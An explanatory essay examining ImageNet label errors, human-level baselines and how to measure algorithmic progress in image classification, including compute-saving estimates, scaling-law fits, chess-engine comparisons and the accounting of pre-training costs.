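The critic thought scores had reached a cap at about human level or a bit below. The usual figure for human error, 5.1% on top-5, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which Olga Russakovsky and colleagues compared people with GoogLeNet. One person got that score by labelling 1,500 test pictures after learning many of the 1,000 classes. A second trained person got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% when compared with the first person and 5.8% when compared with the second, so it already ranked between them.

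In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, the first published result below the better person's 5.1%. By the time of the LessWrong exchange, Noisy Student's error was 1.3%, about a quarter of that person's, so on this measure accuracy was not capped at human level.

Kaiming He's team warned that their result didn't mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. People make mistakes on ImageNet partly because they have to tell apart 120 breeds of dog, and partly because they forget some classes exist.

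The person on LessWrong who disputed the cap cited Beyer and colleagues, who had relabelled the validation images. Beyer's team collected candidate labels from several models and had five people judge each candidate, except on images where all the models agreed with the old label. An image could have several correct labels, and the team dropped 3,163 of the 50,000 images because they were left with no label.

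Judged by the new labels, the old labels were 90.0% accurate and Noisy Student's predictions were 90.55% accurate. The best models were therefore more accurate than the old labels, as the reply had argued, but only by about half a percentage point.

The reply also took the paper to show that models had progressed "much larger" than the raw scores indicate, whereas its abstract describes recent gains as substantially smaller on the new labels. The published accuracies support the abstract:

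| Network | Error on old labels | Error on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Noisy Student | 11.6% | 9.5% |

From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, accuracy rose by 12.3 points on the old labels and by 7.6 on the new ones. Error fell by a factor of 2.1 on the old labels and 1.8 on the new ones, so the recent gains are smaller on the new labels by either measure. In the team's own fit, each point gained on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones for the weaker half of the models and 0.51 for the stronger half.

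The reply relied on a different experiment in the same paper, in which people looked at the models' remaining mistakes. Clear mistakes became steadily rarer in the better models, and many of the other supposed mistakes were correct answers. Bad labels can indeed hide progress. If a model's measured error falls from 24% to 12%, and bad labels account for 6 points both times, its true error has fallen from 18% to 6%, which is a threefold improvement rather than a twofold one. However, the accuracies on the new labels don't show such an effect for recent models. The new labels also have faults, so they don't fully settle the question.

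A model can score well on partly arbitrary labels by learning which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet classes too. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of these pictures, but Noisy Student matched it on 71%. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from learning patterns in how its images were labelled.

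In 2021, ViT-G/14 beat an earlier vision transformer by 1.9 points on the old labels (90.45% against 88.55%) but by only 0.09 points on the new ones. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that the ImageNet task was close to saturation.

Researchers may also have tuned their models to the particular test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new pictures by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new pictures, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test. This is good evidence that the progress wasn't just overfitting to the old pictures. It is weaker evidence about labelling habits, since copying the procedure would have copied many of them.

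In the most recent and most thorough relabelling, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and had them label the validation images from scratch, with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures had more than one correct label and 3.8% showed no ImageNet object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which reviews earlier relabelling work, includes a higher estimate for label errors, about 20%.

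The strongest model tested, EVA-02, scored almost the same on the old labels (91.33%) and the new ones (91.38%). But it was right on about 97% of the pictures whose old label was valid and only about 34% of those whose old label was wrong. These mislabeled pictures make up less than a tenth of those scored but account for about two-thirds of its remaining errors. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the mislabeled pictures.

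The model probably learned these errors from training pictures with similar faults. The pictures may also be harder, and the new annotators weren't experts on animal species, but difficulty alone wouldn't lead a model to choose the same wrong label out of 1,000 so often. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did much worse than EVA-02 on pictures with valid labels (about 81%) but better on pictures with wrong labels (about 44%).

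Bad training labels can also waste compute. Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 900 epochs instead of 90, and its top-1 accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.9%. They then removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels didn't match a stronger model's predictions, and changed the training objective so that a picture could have several labels. With these changes, the tenfold increase in training raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.5%. Some of the poor returns to compute on ImageNet may therefore be due to its labels.

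Still, the models make real mistakes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier study of the remaining errors on pictures with several valid labels. Nearly half were acceptable answers, but human reviewers could readily identify about 40% as errors. The limit on ImageNet accuracy seems to come mostly from the labels and, to a lesser extent, from the models.

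### ImageNet in 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet even though its competition has ended. According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and nearly every recent paper on a new vision architecture reports it. Most researchers still use the original labels from 2012. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) calls ImageNet the standard benchmark for visual recognition models.

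ImageNet is now used mainly to compare designs under similar conditions. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (November 2026) reports, as its main quantitative result, a gain of 0.34 to 1.13 points on six existing classifiers. Differences of this size can be informative when everything else stays the same, but they are small compared with the 12% of labels that are wrong, and label errors can change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

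The largest general-purpose models don't lead on this test. GPT-5.4 got 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones, well below EVA-02 and close to what a ResNet-50 scored on the old labels a decade earlier. Computer vision has advanced since then in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. For example, GPT-5.4 can answer questions about pictures, which a ResNet-50 can't do because it has no way to take a question as input.

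## Can savings be exponential while accuracy gains are logarithmic?

Yes, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy can halve at regular intervals while the accuracy available from a fixed amount of compute rises by only a few points at a time. MobileNet v1, the record holder in April 2017, reached AlexNet's accuracy with an eleventh of AlexNet's training compute. When Hernandez and Brown trained it for the full 90 epochs, it reached 71.0% top-1 accuracy, against about 56% for the modern copy of AlexNet, and still used about a quarter less compute than AlexNet. The same improvement can be reported as an 11-fold compute saving or a gain of about 15 percentage points, depending on whether accuracy or compute is held roughly fixed.

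### Two distances on one graph

On a graph of accuracy against training compute, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten, every method traces a rising curve, and a better method's curve lies further to the left. The horizontal distance between two curves is the compute saved at a given accuracy, and the vertical distance is the accuracy gained at a given amount of compute. If the curves are nearly flat, even a very large saving corresponds to only a small gain in accuracy.

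The simplest assumption is that better methods shift the whole curve left without changing its shape, so the saving is the same at every accuracy. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute this way but calls the picture oversimplified, because a new method can also make the curve steeper.

Under that assumption, suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles every T months and that actual compute stays fixed at C. After t months, effective compute is

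E = C × 2^(t/T)

Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effective compute adds k percentage points. With b as a constant, accuracy is

b + k log₂ E = b + k log₂ C + k × t/T

Accuracy therefore rises linearly with time, by k points every T months. Efficiency grows exponentially with time and accuracy grows logarithmically with effective compute, and these two statements are consistent.

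If the error instead follows a power law with exponent a, and B is a constant, then

error = B × E^(−a) = B × C^(−a) × 2^(−at/T)

If error is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −a, and effective compute doubles every T months, halving the error takes 1/a doublings, or T/a months. With a = 0.1, the compute needed for a fixed result halves ten times in the time the error halves once. The error also falls exponentially, but much more slowly, and the gains in percentage points shrink over time.

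One version of the critic's claim does conflict with exponential savings. If accuracy rose logarithmically with both effective compute and calendar years, effective compute would have grown only as a fixed power of the number of years, which is slower than any exponential. But the accuracy records don't establish this, because an exponential fall in error fits them almost as well as a logarithmic curve does. If error falls as a power of effective compute, steady exponential savings would produce shrinking gains in accuracy.

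### Fitting the curve to real models

To estimate the curve itself, Erdil and Besiroglu extended the ImageNet dataset that Thompson and colleagues had collected. They report a size of 124 models, which is probably the size after the extension, since the original dataset had 166 models but operation counts for only 62 of them.

They took at most three models from each research paper and excluded any from an architecture search. The second rule would exclude EfficientNet-b0, the final model in the 44-fold comparison. They calculated training compute from the network's design and number of epochs, or from the chips used and the training time. When they didn't know what share of its chips' peak speed a team had achieved, they often assumed 30%.

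Erdil and Besiroglu modelled top-1 accuracy as the product of two factors, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(u) × σ(v)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With their estimates filled in, the two inputs are:

u = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

Compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The terms with years represent algorithmic progress. The full model also has a random error term, because classifiers from the same year with the same compute and data differ in accuracy.

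For AlexNet, the compute factor is 0.71 and the data factor is 0.86, which gives 61% accuracy. (Erdil and Besiroglu put its actual accuracy at about 63%, higher than the 56% of the modern copy.) Because the factors multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. With AlexNet's training images and the data efficiency of 2012, even unlimited compute would give only 86%. When both factors are close to 1, the error is approximately the sum of two power laws, one in compute and one in data, which is the usual form of a scaling law.

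The doubling time comes from comparing the year term with the compute term. One year of progress adds 0.159 to u. Multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, adds the same amount, so progress is equivalent to doubling compute about every eight months. The published figure is slightly longer, 8.95 months, because it is an average over many refits to resampled data. Its 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which includes OpenAI's 16 months.

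The paper also describes the growth in effective compute as about 101% a year. That number is a difference in natural logarithms, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, though the percentage is easy to misread as a doubling.

The estimated coefficient for progress in using data was 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so it could not be distinguished from zero. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that better algorithms mainly use compute more efficiently. However, the evidence about data is weak. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one of the researchers said that more than half of the models used the same training set. The researchers also had to add a statistical penalty that pulled the estimates towards zero, because without it the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resampled datasets.

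### Dividing the credit

How much of an accuracy gain is credited to algorithms and how much to compute depends on which is added first, because the first gets more of the credit. In the fitted model, giving AlexNet 100 times more compute and five years of better algorithms, with the data factor unchanged, raises its accuracy from 60.7% to 78.4%. Compute adds 10.5 percentage points of that gain if it comes first and 6.2 if it comes second, while algorithms add 11.5 if they come first and 7.2 if they come second.

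Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging over every possible order. In the example, algorithms get 9.4 points and compute gets 8.4. With data as a third input there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for pairs of well-known models:

| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
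| AlexNet | BiT-L (a large ResNet) | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 (a vision transformer) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e (a larger vision transformer) | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the gains to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The share for algorithms was higher in the early years than later. For these four pairs, measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points gives almost the same shares.

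The 45% share attributed to algorithms is hard to compare with a 44-fold saving, because the share also depends on how much compute and data grew. If compute and data had grown faster, the share would have been smaller even with the same rate of algorithmic improvement.

### How long it takes to halve the error

With a compute exponent of 0.154, halving the compute-limited part of the error takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much effective compute, which is 6.5 doublings. If actual compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress takes about five years to provide that increase at nine months per doubling, and nearly nine years at 16 months.

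The factor of 90 is very uncertain. The interval for the exponent, from 0.075 to 0.229, corresponds to factors from about 10,000 down to about 20. Erdil and Besiroglu call it a 95% interval in one place and a 90% interval in another. The 500-fold estimate from Thompson's team is well within that range, although they measured operations per pass instead of training compute.

The simple rule also works only when the error is already small. At AlexNet's level, the compute-limited part of the error is 29%. Under the exact formula, halving that part takes about 300 times more effective compute, or 8.2 doublings. That would take about six years at the faster pace and 11 at the slower one. Total error would then fall only from 39% to 27%, because the part due to limited data remains.

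The next table follows the fitted curve for someone who always has AlexNet's compute and training images and benefits only from better use of compute:

| Effective compute (AlexNet = 1) | Years at 9 months per doubling | Years at 16 months per doubling | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.7% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 66.4% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 71.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 75.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 17.7 | 77.9% |

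Each row represents the same proportional gain in efficiency, but the increase in accuracy shrinks from nearly six points to under three. A plot of only the first column would show rapid exponential progress, while a plot of only the last would show progress slowing.

The fitted curve may understate the gains in accuracy. An 11-fold saving at AlexNet's level corresponds to about six points on the curve, but MobileNet gained about 15. One likely reason is that MobileNet saved more than 11-fold at accuracies above AlexNet's. The curve averages over many models, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using it far outside the range of their data.

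The formula also assumes no minimum error rate, so accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute and data. On LessWrong, one of the researchers estimated that at least 1–2% of the images had wrong labels and thought this mattered little for models at around 90% accuracy. Later relabelling found considerably more wrong labels, though the best models reproduce some of them. If part of the error is unavoidable, halving the avoidable part probably takes less than 90 times more effective compute. A minimum error rate would affect the doubling time less, because the doubling time depends on the ratio of two coefficients that would be distorted in similar ways.

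### Was the constant rate found or assumed?

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate each year separately. They warn against reading this assumption as a finding. Their formula multiplies the year by a single coefficient, so fitting it can produce only one rate. If algorithms had improved quickly until 2016 and slowly afterwards, the fit would have returned something like an average of the two rates.

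The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) also points out that the method in effect averages over accuracy levels to get a single growth rate, and that it relies on a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

OpenAI's six records at AlexNet's level come from direct measurements, but they can't settle the question either. If efficiency grew as the cube of (1 + years/3.2), counting from June 2012, its doubling time lengthened from nine months at the start to 28 months by 2019. With the dates in OpenAI's data file, *AI and Efficiency*, this cubic curve is typically off by 28% on the later five records, compared with 22% for the best exponential through AlexNet.

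The exponential fits slightly better, but the two curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.5 in those seven years. The choice of learning-rate schedule alone often changed Hernandez and Brown's measurements by a factor of 2 to 4. By mid-2026, however, the exponential implies that efficiency has grown about 2,000-fold since AlexNet, while the cubic implies about 155-fold. A longer series would therefore be the easiest way to tell a constant rate from a slowing one.

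Within a short period, one would need many more measurements per year. Researchers could retrain several methods from each year on the same images, with similar tuning effort and widely varying compute. They could then estimate each year's progress separately and see whether it shrinks over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) takes a similar approach with existing language models, estimating a separate effect for each period. It also tests whether the returns to compute changed between periods and finds no statistically significant change.

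Hernandez and Brown describe an older field with better data, mixed-integer optimisation. Robert Bixby compared successive versions of commercial programs for these mathematical problems on the same hardware. On 1,892 problems, the programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. The trend was smooth partly because it combined so many problems of different difficulty. Bixby ran a company that sold such programs, which gave him a reason to show large gains. Still, his series rests on far more evidence than six record holders on one test.

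Hernandez and Brown also said that gains of only about twofold every five years would convince them that progress had slowed. That is a demanding test, because on the cubic curve the doubling time wouldn't reach five years until late 2030, even though progress would have been slowing all along.

Efficiency can also improve at a constant yearly rate while returns to research fall. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think this increase was probably important for keeping up the pace. If so, later doublings of efficiency cost more than earlier ones.

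### Separating time from compute

Researchers generally used more compute each year, while algorithms also improved. A reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if compute had risen in perfect step with the year, no statistical method could have separated their effects. The reader suggested that the estimate was possible because papers from the same year used quite different amounts of compute, and one of the researchers behind it confirmed this. Researchers can estimate the effect of extra compute by comparing models from the same year, and the effect of better algorithms by comparing models from different years that used similar compute.

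This reply answers the objection in its simplest form, but the data are too limited to show whether better algorithms are more useful to people with more compute. The researcher said that the formula treats better algorithms and more compute as substitutes, and that they hadn't inferred this from the data. He also expected some bias, because newer techniques often do worse than older ones on small compute budgets and few people try to fix that. This can make compute look more important than it is.

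Differences within a year can also mislead. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that teams with better algorithms may choose to use more compute, so the gains from both are attributed to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a simple regression of this kind for language models, acknowledges that when algorithms and compute improve together, it is hard to separate their effects.

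Another commenter on Epoch AI's post objected that compute itself causes algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods by running many experiments. The dataset counts only the compute used in each final training run. On this view, the estimates describe what happened while compute was growing and can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Someone else replied that most of these experiments are small, so halting the largest runs wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that, for language models, steady growth in compute may also explain much of the apparent trend over time.

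The exchange on LessWrong didn't resolve this, but it suggests that the fixed-compute calculations apply only to a single team whose budget stays the same while everyone else keeps experimenting with more compute. If compute stopped growing for the whole field, the doubling time might well be longer than either nine or 16 months.

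## What does a saving measured at AlexNet's level leave out?

The 44-fold saving depends only on the part of training that takes a network to 79.1% top-5 accuracy. ResNet-50 passed that level after 8 of its 90 epochs, and nothing it learned in the other 82 affects the comparison. As a result, some networks that were clear advances look poor in Hernandez and Brown's results:

| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Compute to match AlexNet | Compute for all 90 epochs | Final top-5 accuracy |
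|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | 1 | 79.1% |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 1.4 | 10 | 86.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 1.2 | 15 | not given |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 0.45 | 5 | 92.8% |

VGG-11 and the wide ResNet, a version of ResNet-50 with broader layers, needed more compute than AlexNet did to reach AlexNet's accuracy. But VGG-11 and ResNet-50 finished training far more accurate than AlexNet, and the wide ResNet almost certainly did too, since it matched AlexNet's accuracy after only 7 epochs.

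VGG-11 used more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy AlexNet could reach, so it counts as a step backwards if the target is 79%. But it is far ahead at a target of 85%, which AlexNet could not have reached by training for longer because its accuracy had almost stopped rising.

A saving measured at AlexNet's level leaves out how much accuracy improved at roughly fixed compute over the same seven years. EfficientNet-b1 reached 92.9% accuracy, ResNet-50's level, with about 28% less training compute than AlexNet had used to reach 79.1%. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) makes a similar comparison for running a trained network. AlexNet gets 56.5% top-1 accuracy, and EfficientNet-b1 gets about 79% with the same number of operations per image.

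### How much does the accuracy level matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve to ImageNet models and used it to estimate how quickly the compute needed for different accuracies fell. The first two columns below are theirs. The third, calculated from the same formula, is the compute a 2012 method needs divided by the compute a 2019 method needs if both train on ImageNet's own 1.28 million pictures.

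| Top-1 accuracy | Time for compute to halve | Implied saving, 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2,000-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 2,600-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 6,800-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 110,000-fold |
| 88% | 0.7 months | undefined |

These savings are much larger than 44-fold because efficiency doubles about twice as fast on the fitted curve as OpenAI measured. Their sizes are less informative than the pattern, which is that a modest difference in doubling time, from 7.7 months to 5.4, becomes a more than 50-fold difference in the total saving after seven years.

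The halving time shrinks because the formula puts a ceiling on accuracy for any given set of training pictures. For ImageNet's pictures, the ceiling was about 87% in 2017 and rose by roughly 0.2 points a year as methods made better use of data. The rising ceiling lowers the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy by only about 5% a year, but it lowers the compute needed to reach 84%, which is close to the ceiling, by almost 40% a year. Methods also got steadily better at using compute, which further reduces the amount needed for both targets.

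The halving time of 0.7 months in the last row means little. In the formula, the ceiling doesn't pass 88% until 2023, the year after the paper came out, and before then no amount of compute is enough to reach that target. As the ceiling passes the target, the compute needed falls from infinity to a finite number, so a halving time calculated near that moment can be almost arbitrarily short. Over seven years, a halving time of 0.7 months would mean more than 100 halvings.

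The other rows aren't measurements either. They differ only because the ceiling rises, and the coefficient that sets that rise is not distinguishable from zero. If it were zero, the halving time would be about eight months at every accuracy below the ceiling. The table therefore illustrates how much the choice of target could matter, but is weak evidence of its actual effect.

Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's low accuracy as one reason they found a doubling time of nine months when OpenAI found 16. This seems to explain very little of the gap, since even the 60% target in their table gives 7.7 months. Lowering the target to AlexNet's 56.5% makes almost no difference.

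In direct measurements, the rate of savings does not depend strongly on the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found that training efficiency doubled in nearly the same time at AlexNet's level as at ResNet-50's. The compute needed to run a trained network halved every 15 months at AlexNet's level and every 13 months at ResNet-50's.

However, the comparison at ResNet-50's level starts with ResNet-50 in 2015, so it leaves out the improvements made between AlexNet and ResNet-50, which probably account for much of the progress at that level. A full comparison would require measuring how much compute the methods of 2012 would have used to reach 92.9%, and nobody has done that.

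### The first time anyone reaches a level

Hernandez and Brown made a broader version of this argument. A saving can only be measured after some network has reached the target, so the measurement starts from the first success. But that success may itself have needed far less compute than scaling up earlier methods would have. They concluded that the 44-fold figure "may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress on image classification" and listed this among the main limitations of their work.

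Their main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. DQN was an earlier program that had learned to play Atari video games. They suggested that simply enlarging DQN until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. They also considered the extreme case of solving a problem by trying every possibility. Compared with that, almost any method that works in practice saves an astronomical amount of compute.

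The logic is sound, but the numbers are conjecture. Nobody enlarged DQN in this way, and Hernandez and Brown present the 1,000-fold figure as a hypothetical. They also suggest, without measuring it, that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain or more. Nearly any useful program needs far less compute than trying every possibility, so that comparison can't show whether progress was unusually fast between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that such comparisons can produce astronomical numbers without much meaning.

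*Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives some evidence of what AlexNet's rivals could do. It improved a method based on Fisher vectors, a hand-designed way of summarising the small patterns in a picture. On the test pictures from the 2010 competition, the standard version reached 76.4% top-5 accuracy, and adding a layer raised this to 79.2%. AlexNet's design scored 81.7% on the same pictures, or 83.0% when its answers were averaged over several altered copies of each picture.

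Training the improved version took about a day on 200 processor cores. Simonyan and colleagues described this as less computation than training a deep convolutional network requires, though they didn't count operations. So a method built on hand-designed features came within 2.5 points of AlexNet with a modest amount of compute, which makes it less plausible that reaching AlexNet's accuracy any other way would have taken an astronomical amount.

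The extra layer was borrowed from deep networks, though, so this isn't a clean test. The standard version was more than five points behind AlexNet, and nobody knows how much compute would have closed that gap. Coming close to AlexNet also doesn't mean that hand-designed features could have reached ResNet-50's accuracy.

Any saving that AlexNet made had already happened by June 2012, so including it would raise the total but not the pace of the following seven years. The argument applies to those years only because later networks also reached new accuracy levels. ResNet-50's accuracy is one example, and the 44-fold figure plausibly understates progress there, though by an unknown amount.

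### Running the test backwards

OpenAI asked how little compute a new network needs to match an old one. In reply to johnswentworth's LessWrong post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023), a commenter said it would be more interesting to ask how much training the old networks need to match the best current ones. The commenter wondered whether AlexNet could reach that level without an astronomical amount of training.

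Longer training alone, with the same design and number of weights, would almost certainly not bring AlexNet to the accuracy of later networks. A fixed network eventually stops improving, as ResNet-50 did when Beyer's team trained it ten times longer. If AlexNet stops short of the later networks' accuracy, the compute it would need to match them is infinite.

A fairer version of the test would let the old design grow. On Erdil and Besiroglu's curve, reaching 80% top-1 accuracy would take about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute. Reaching 87% would be impossible, because it is above the ceiling for 2012 methods on ImageNet's own pictures. These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the data, so they show how the answer can become infinite but aren't forecasts of an actual experiment.

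Allowing more training pictures as well could make the answer finite again. Hernandez and Brown mean something close to this by scaling up an old model, which involves more compute, more weights, enough extra data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but this couldn't be observed. One could approximate it by hiring physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning and keeping recent results from them, but they judged that this would be very expensive.

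An infinite answer shows that the old method can't do the task, but it gives no doubling time. For such cases Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. They also suggest extending the curves of older methods to estimate training runs that would cost too much.

If the old and new curves have the same shape and one is further to the left, both tests give the same ratio. If the new curve is steeper or has a higher ceiling, the reverse test gives a larger ratio. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often confuse the two definitions and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ. In one example from language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a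 harder one.

### Better methods or bigger computers?

Such differences arise partly because researchers design methods for the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) distinguished software that is simply better from software that is better suited to larger machines. A method suited to larger machines may be useless on an old computer and still be a large improvement on a new one.

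In sorting and searching, which program is faster can depend on the size of the problem. Suppose one program takes N² steps to solve a problem of size N, and another takes 1,000 × N. For a problem of size 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second 100,000. For a problem of size 100,000, the first takes 10 billion steps and the second only 100 million. Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar plausibly happens in machine learning, where people adopt methods that do well at large scale even if they do worse at small scale.

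Christiano proposed testing this with two chess programs from different periods, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. The programs would first play on old hardware, with the new program's compute cut until they were evenly matched. They would then play on modern hardware, with the old program's compute raised until it caught up. In his invented example, the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power. The general improvement would then be 100-fold, and adaptation to bigger computers would account for another factor of 100.

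OpenAI's measurement resembles the match on old hardware, because it tests new networks at the level AlexNet was built for. Christiano warned that such a test understates progress to the extent that people have stopped working on the old task. In image classification, some people were still designing networks to run on little compute, such as the MobileNets and ShuffleNets.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, could examine per move. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the twelfth by 335. Gaining 14 points therefore takes twice the compute near the top of this range, but only about 3% more at the bottom. The same gain in playing strength can look like a large or a tiny compute saving, depending on where one measures it.

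Hippke also tried the reverse test, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 19 months, although Hippke tested only very fast games. A much older program, Rebel 6.0, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so Hippke could not calculate from the result how much more compute it would have needed to match Stockfish.

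These experiments used different pairs of programs, so they don't give both of Christiano's numbers for any one pair. But they show that the reverse test can give a moderate result for programs eight years apart and no usable result for programs much further apart.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2022 he rebuilt a network from 1989 that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 tiny pictures. Karpathy's copy got 82 of 2,007 test pictures wrong. He then reduced the mistakes to 32 by adding modern techniques, including a different training objective, a newer optimiser, slightly shifted copies of the pictures and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

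Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as an improvement without additional compute, which is true of running the network but not of training it. Karpathy raised the number of passes through the training images from 23 to 80, so training took almost four times as long. More passes alone don't explain the gain, since he found they made little difference to the original version.

Some modern ideas didn't help at this size. Karpathy built a miniature vision transformer with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 network, and it couldn't match the convolutional one. He thought that residual connections and batch normalisation, which Hernandez and Brown credit with part of the 44-fold saving, matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that further progress in 1989 would eventually have required a bigger computer. His results support Christiano's distinction, since dropout and shifted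 pictures helped a very small network while the transformer design did not. But one person's work on one tiny task can't settle which techniques depend on scale, and the small transformer might have performed as well with more tuning.

Methods may also favour large scale because researchers have had more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, slow progress at a low accuracy level would reflect what researchers chose to work on as well as what was possible.

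### What this means for the critic's objection

Within ImageNet, the evidence suggests that savings measured at AlexNet's accuracy understate progress. ResNet-50 looks barely better than AlexNet at that level, even though AlexNet can't reach ResNet-50's accuracy. One might expect the opposite from the LessWrong critic's argument that savings on a solved task exaggerate progress, since AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target.

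This doesn't refute the critic's complaint about years of tuning on the same pictures. That complaint applies to 93% accuracy on ImageNet as much as to 79%, so choosing a harder target there can't remove the advantage of already knowing what works.

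## How much of the saving comes from already knowing the answer?

The LessWrong critic argued that a task becomes easy to solve faster once somebody has solved it. His examples ranged from copying AlexNet's weights to choosing better settings in the light of what had worked. These shortcuts reuse different things, and only one of them can have contributed to the 44-fold figure:

| Shortcut | What it reuses | Can it be in the 44-fold figure? |
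|---|---|---|
| Copying | The finished weights for the same task | No |
| Transfer | Weights learned on another task | No |
| Warm-starting | Weights already trained on the same task or on part of its data | No |
| Reused knowledge | Designs, schedules and settings that worked on the same benchmark | Yes |

Hernandez and Brown started every network from random weights, so none of them inherited anything from AlexNet's training. But the people who designed the later networks had years of experience with what worked on ImageNet. (Training one network on another's answers, called distillation, is a further shortcut that matters more for language models.)

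Already knowing the answer can by itself save a lot of compute, as it did for Rerun, OpenAI's Dota program. Hernandez and Brown didn't estimate how much such knowledge contributed in image classification. The evidence below gives a rough idea and shows how leaving out the compute used to find the first solution changes a measured saving.

### Who pays for pre-training?

Transfer usually has two stages. Pre-training produces weights from a large dataset, and fine-tuning adapts them to a particular task. Suppose that a task costs 100 units of compute from scratch, that pre-training costs 1,000 units and that fine-tuning costs 1. The saving then depends on how many tasks share the pre-training:

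| What the count includes | Cost per task | Compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 100-fold saving |
| Pre-training for one task | 1,001 | Tenfold loss |
| Pre-training shared among 10 tasks | 101 | About even |
| Pre-training shared among 100 tasks | 11 | 9-fold saving |
| Pre-training shared among 1,000 tasks | 2 | 50-fold saving |

Someone who downloads free weights needs compute only for fine-tuning, but an estimate of how much compute the whole field needs has to include the pre-training.

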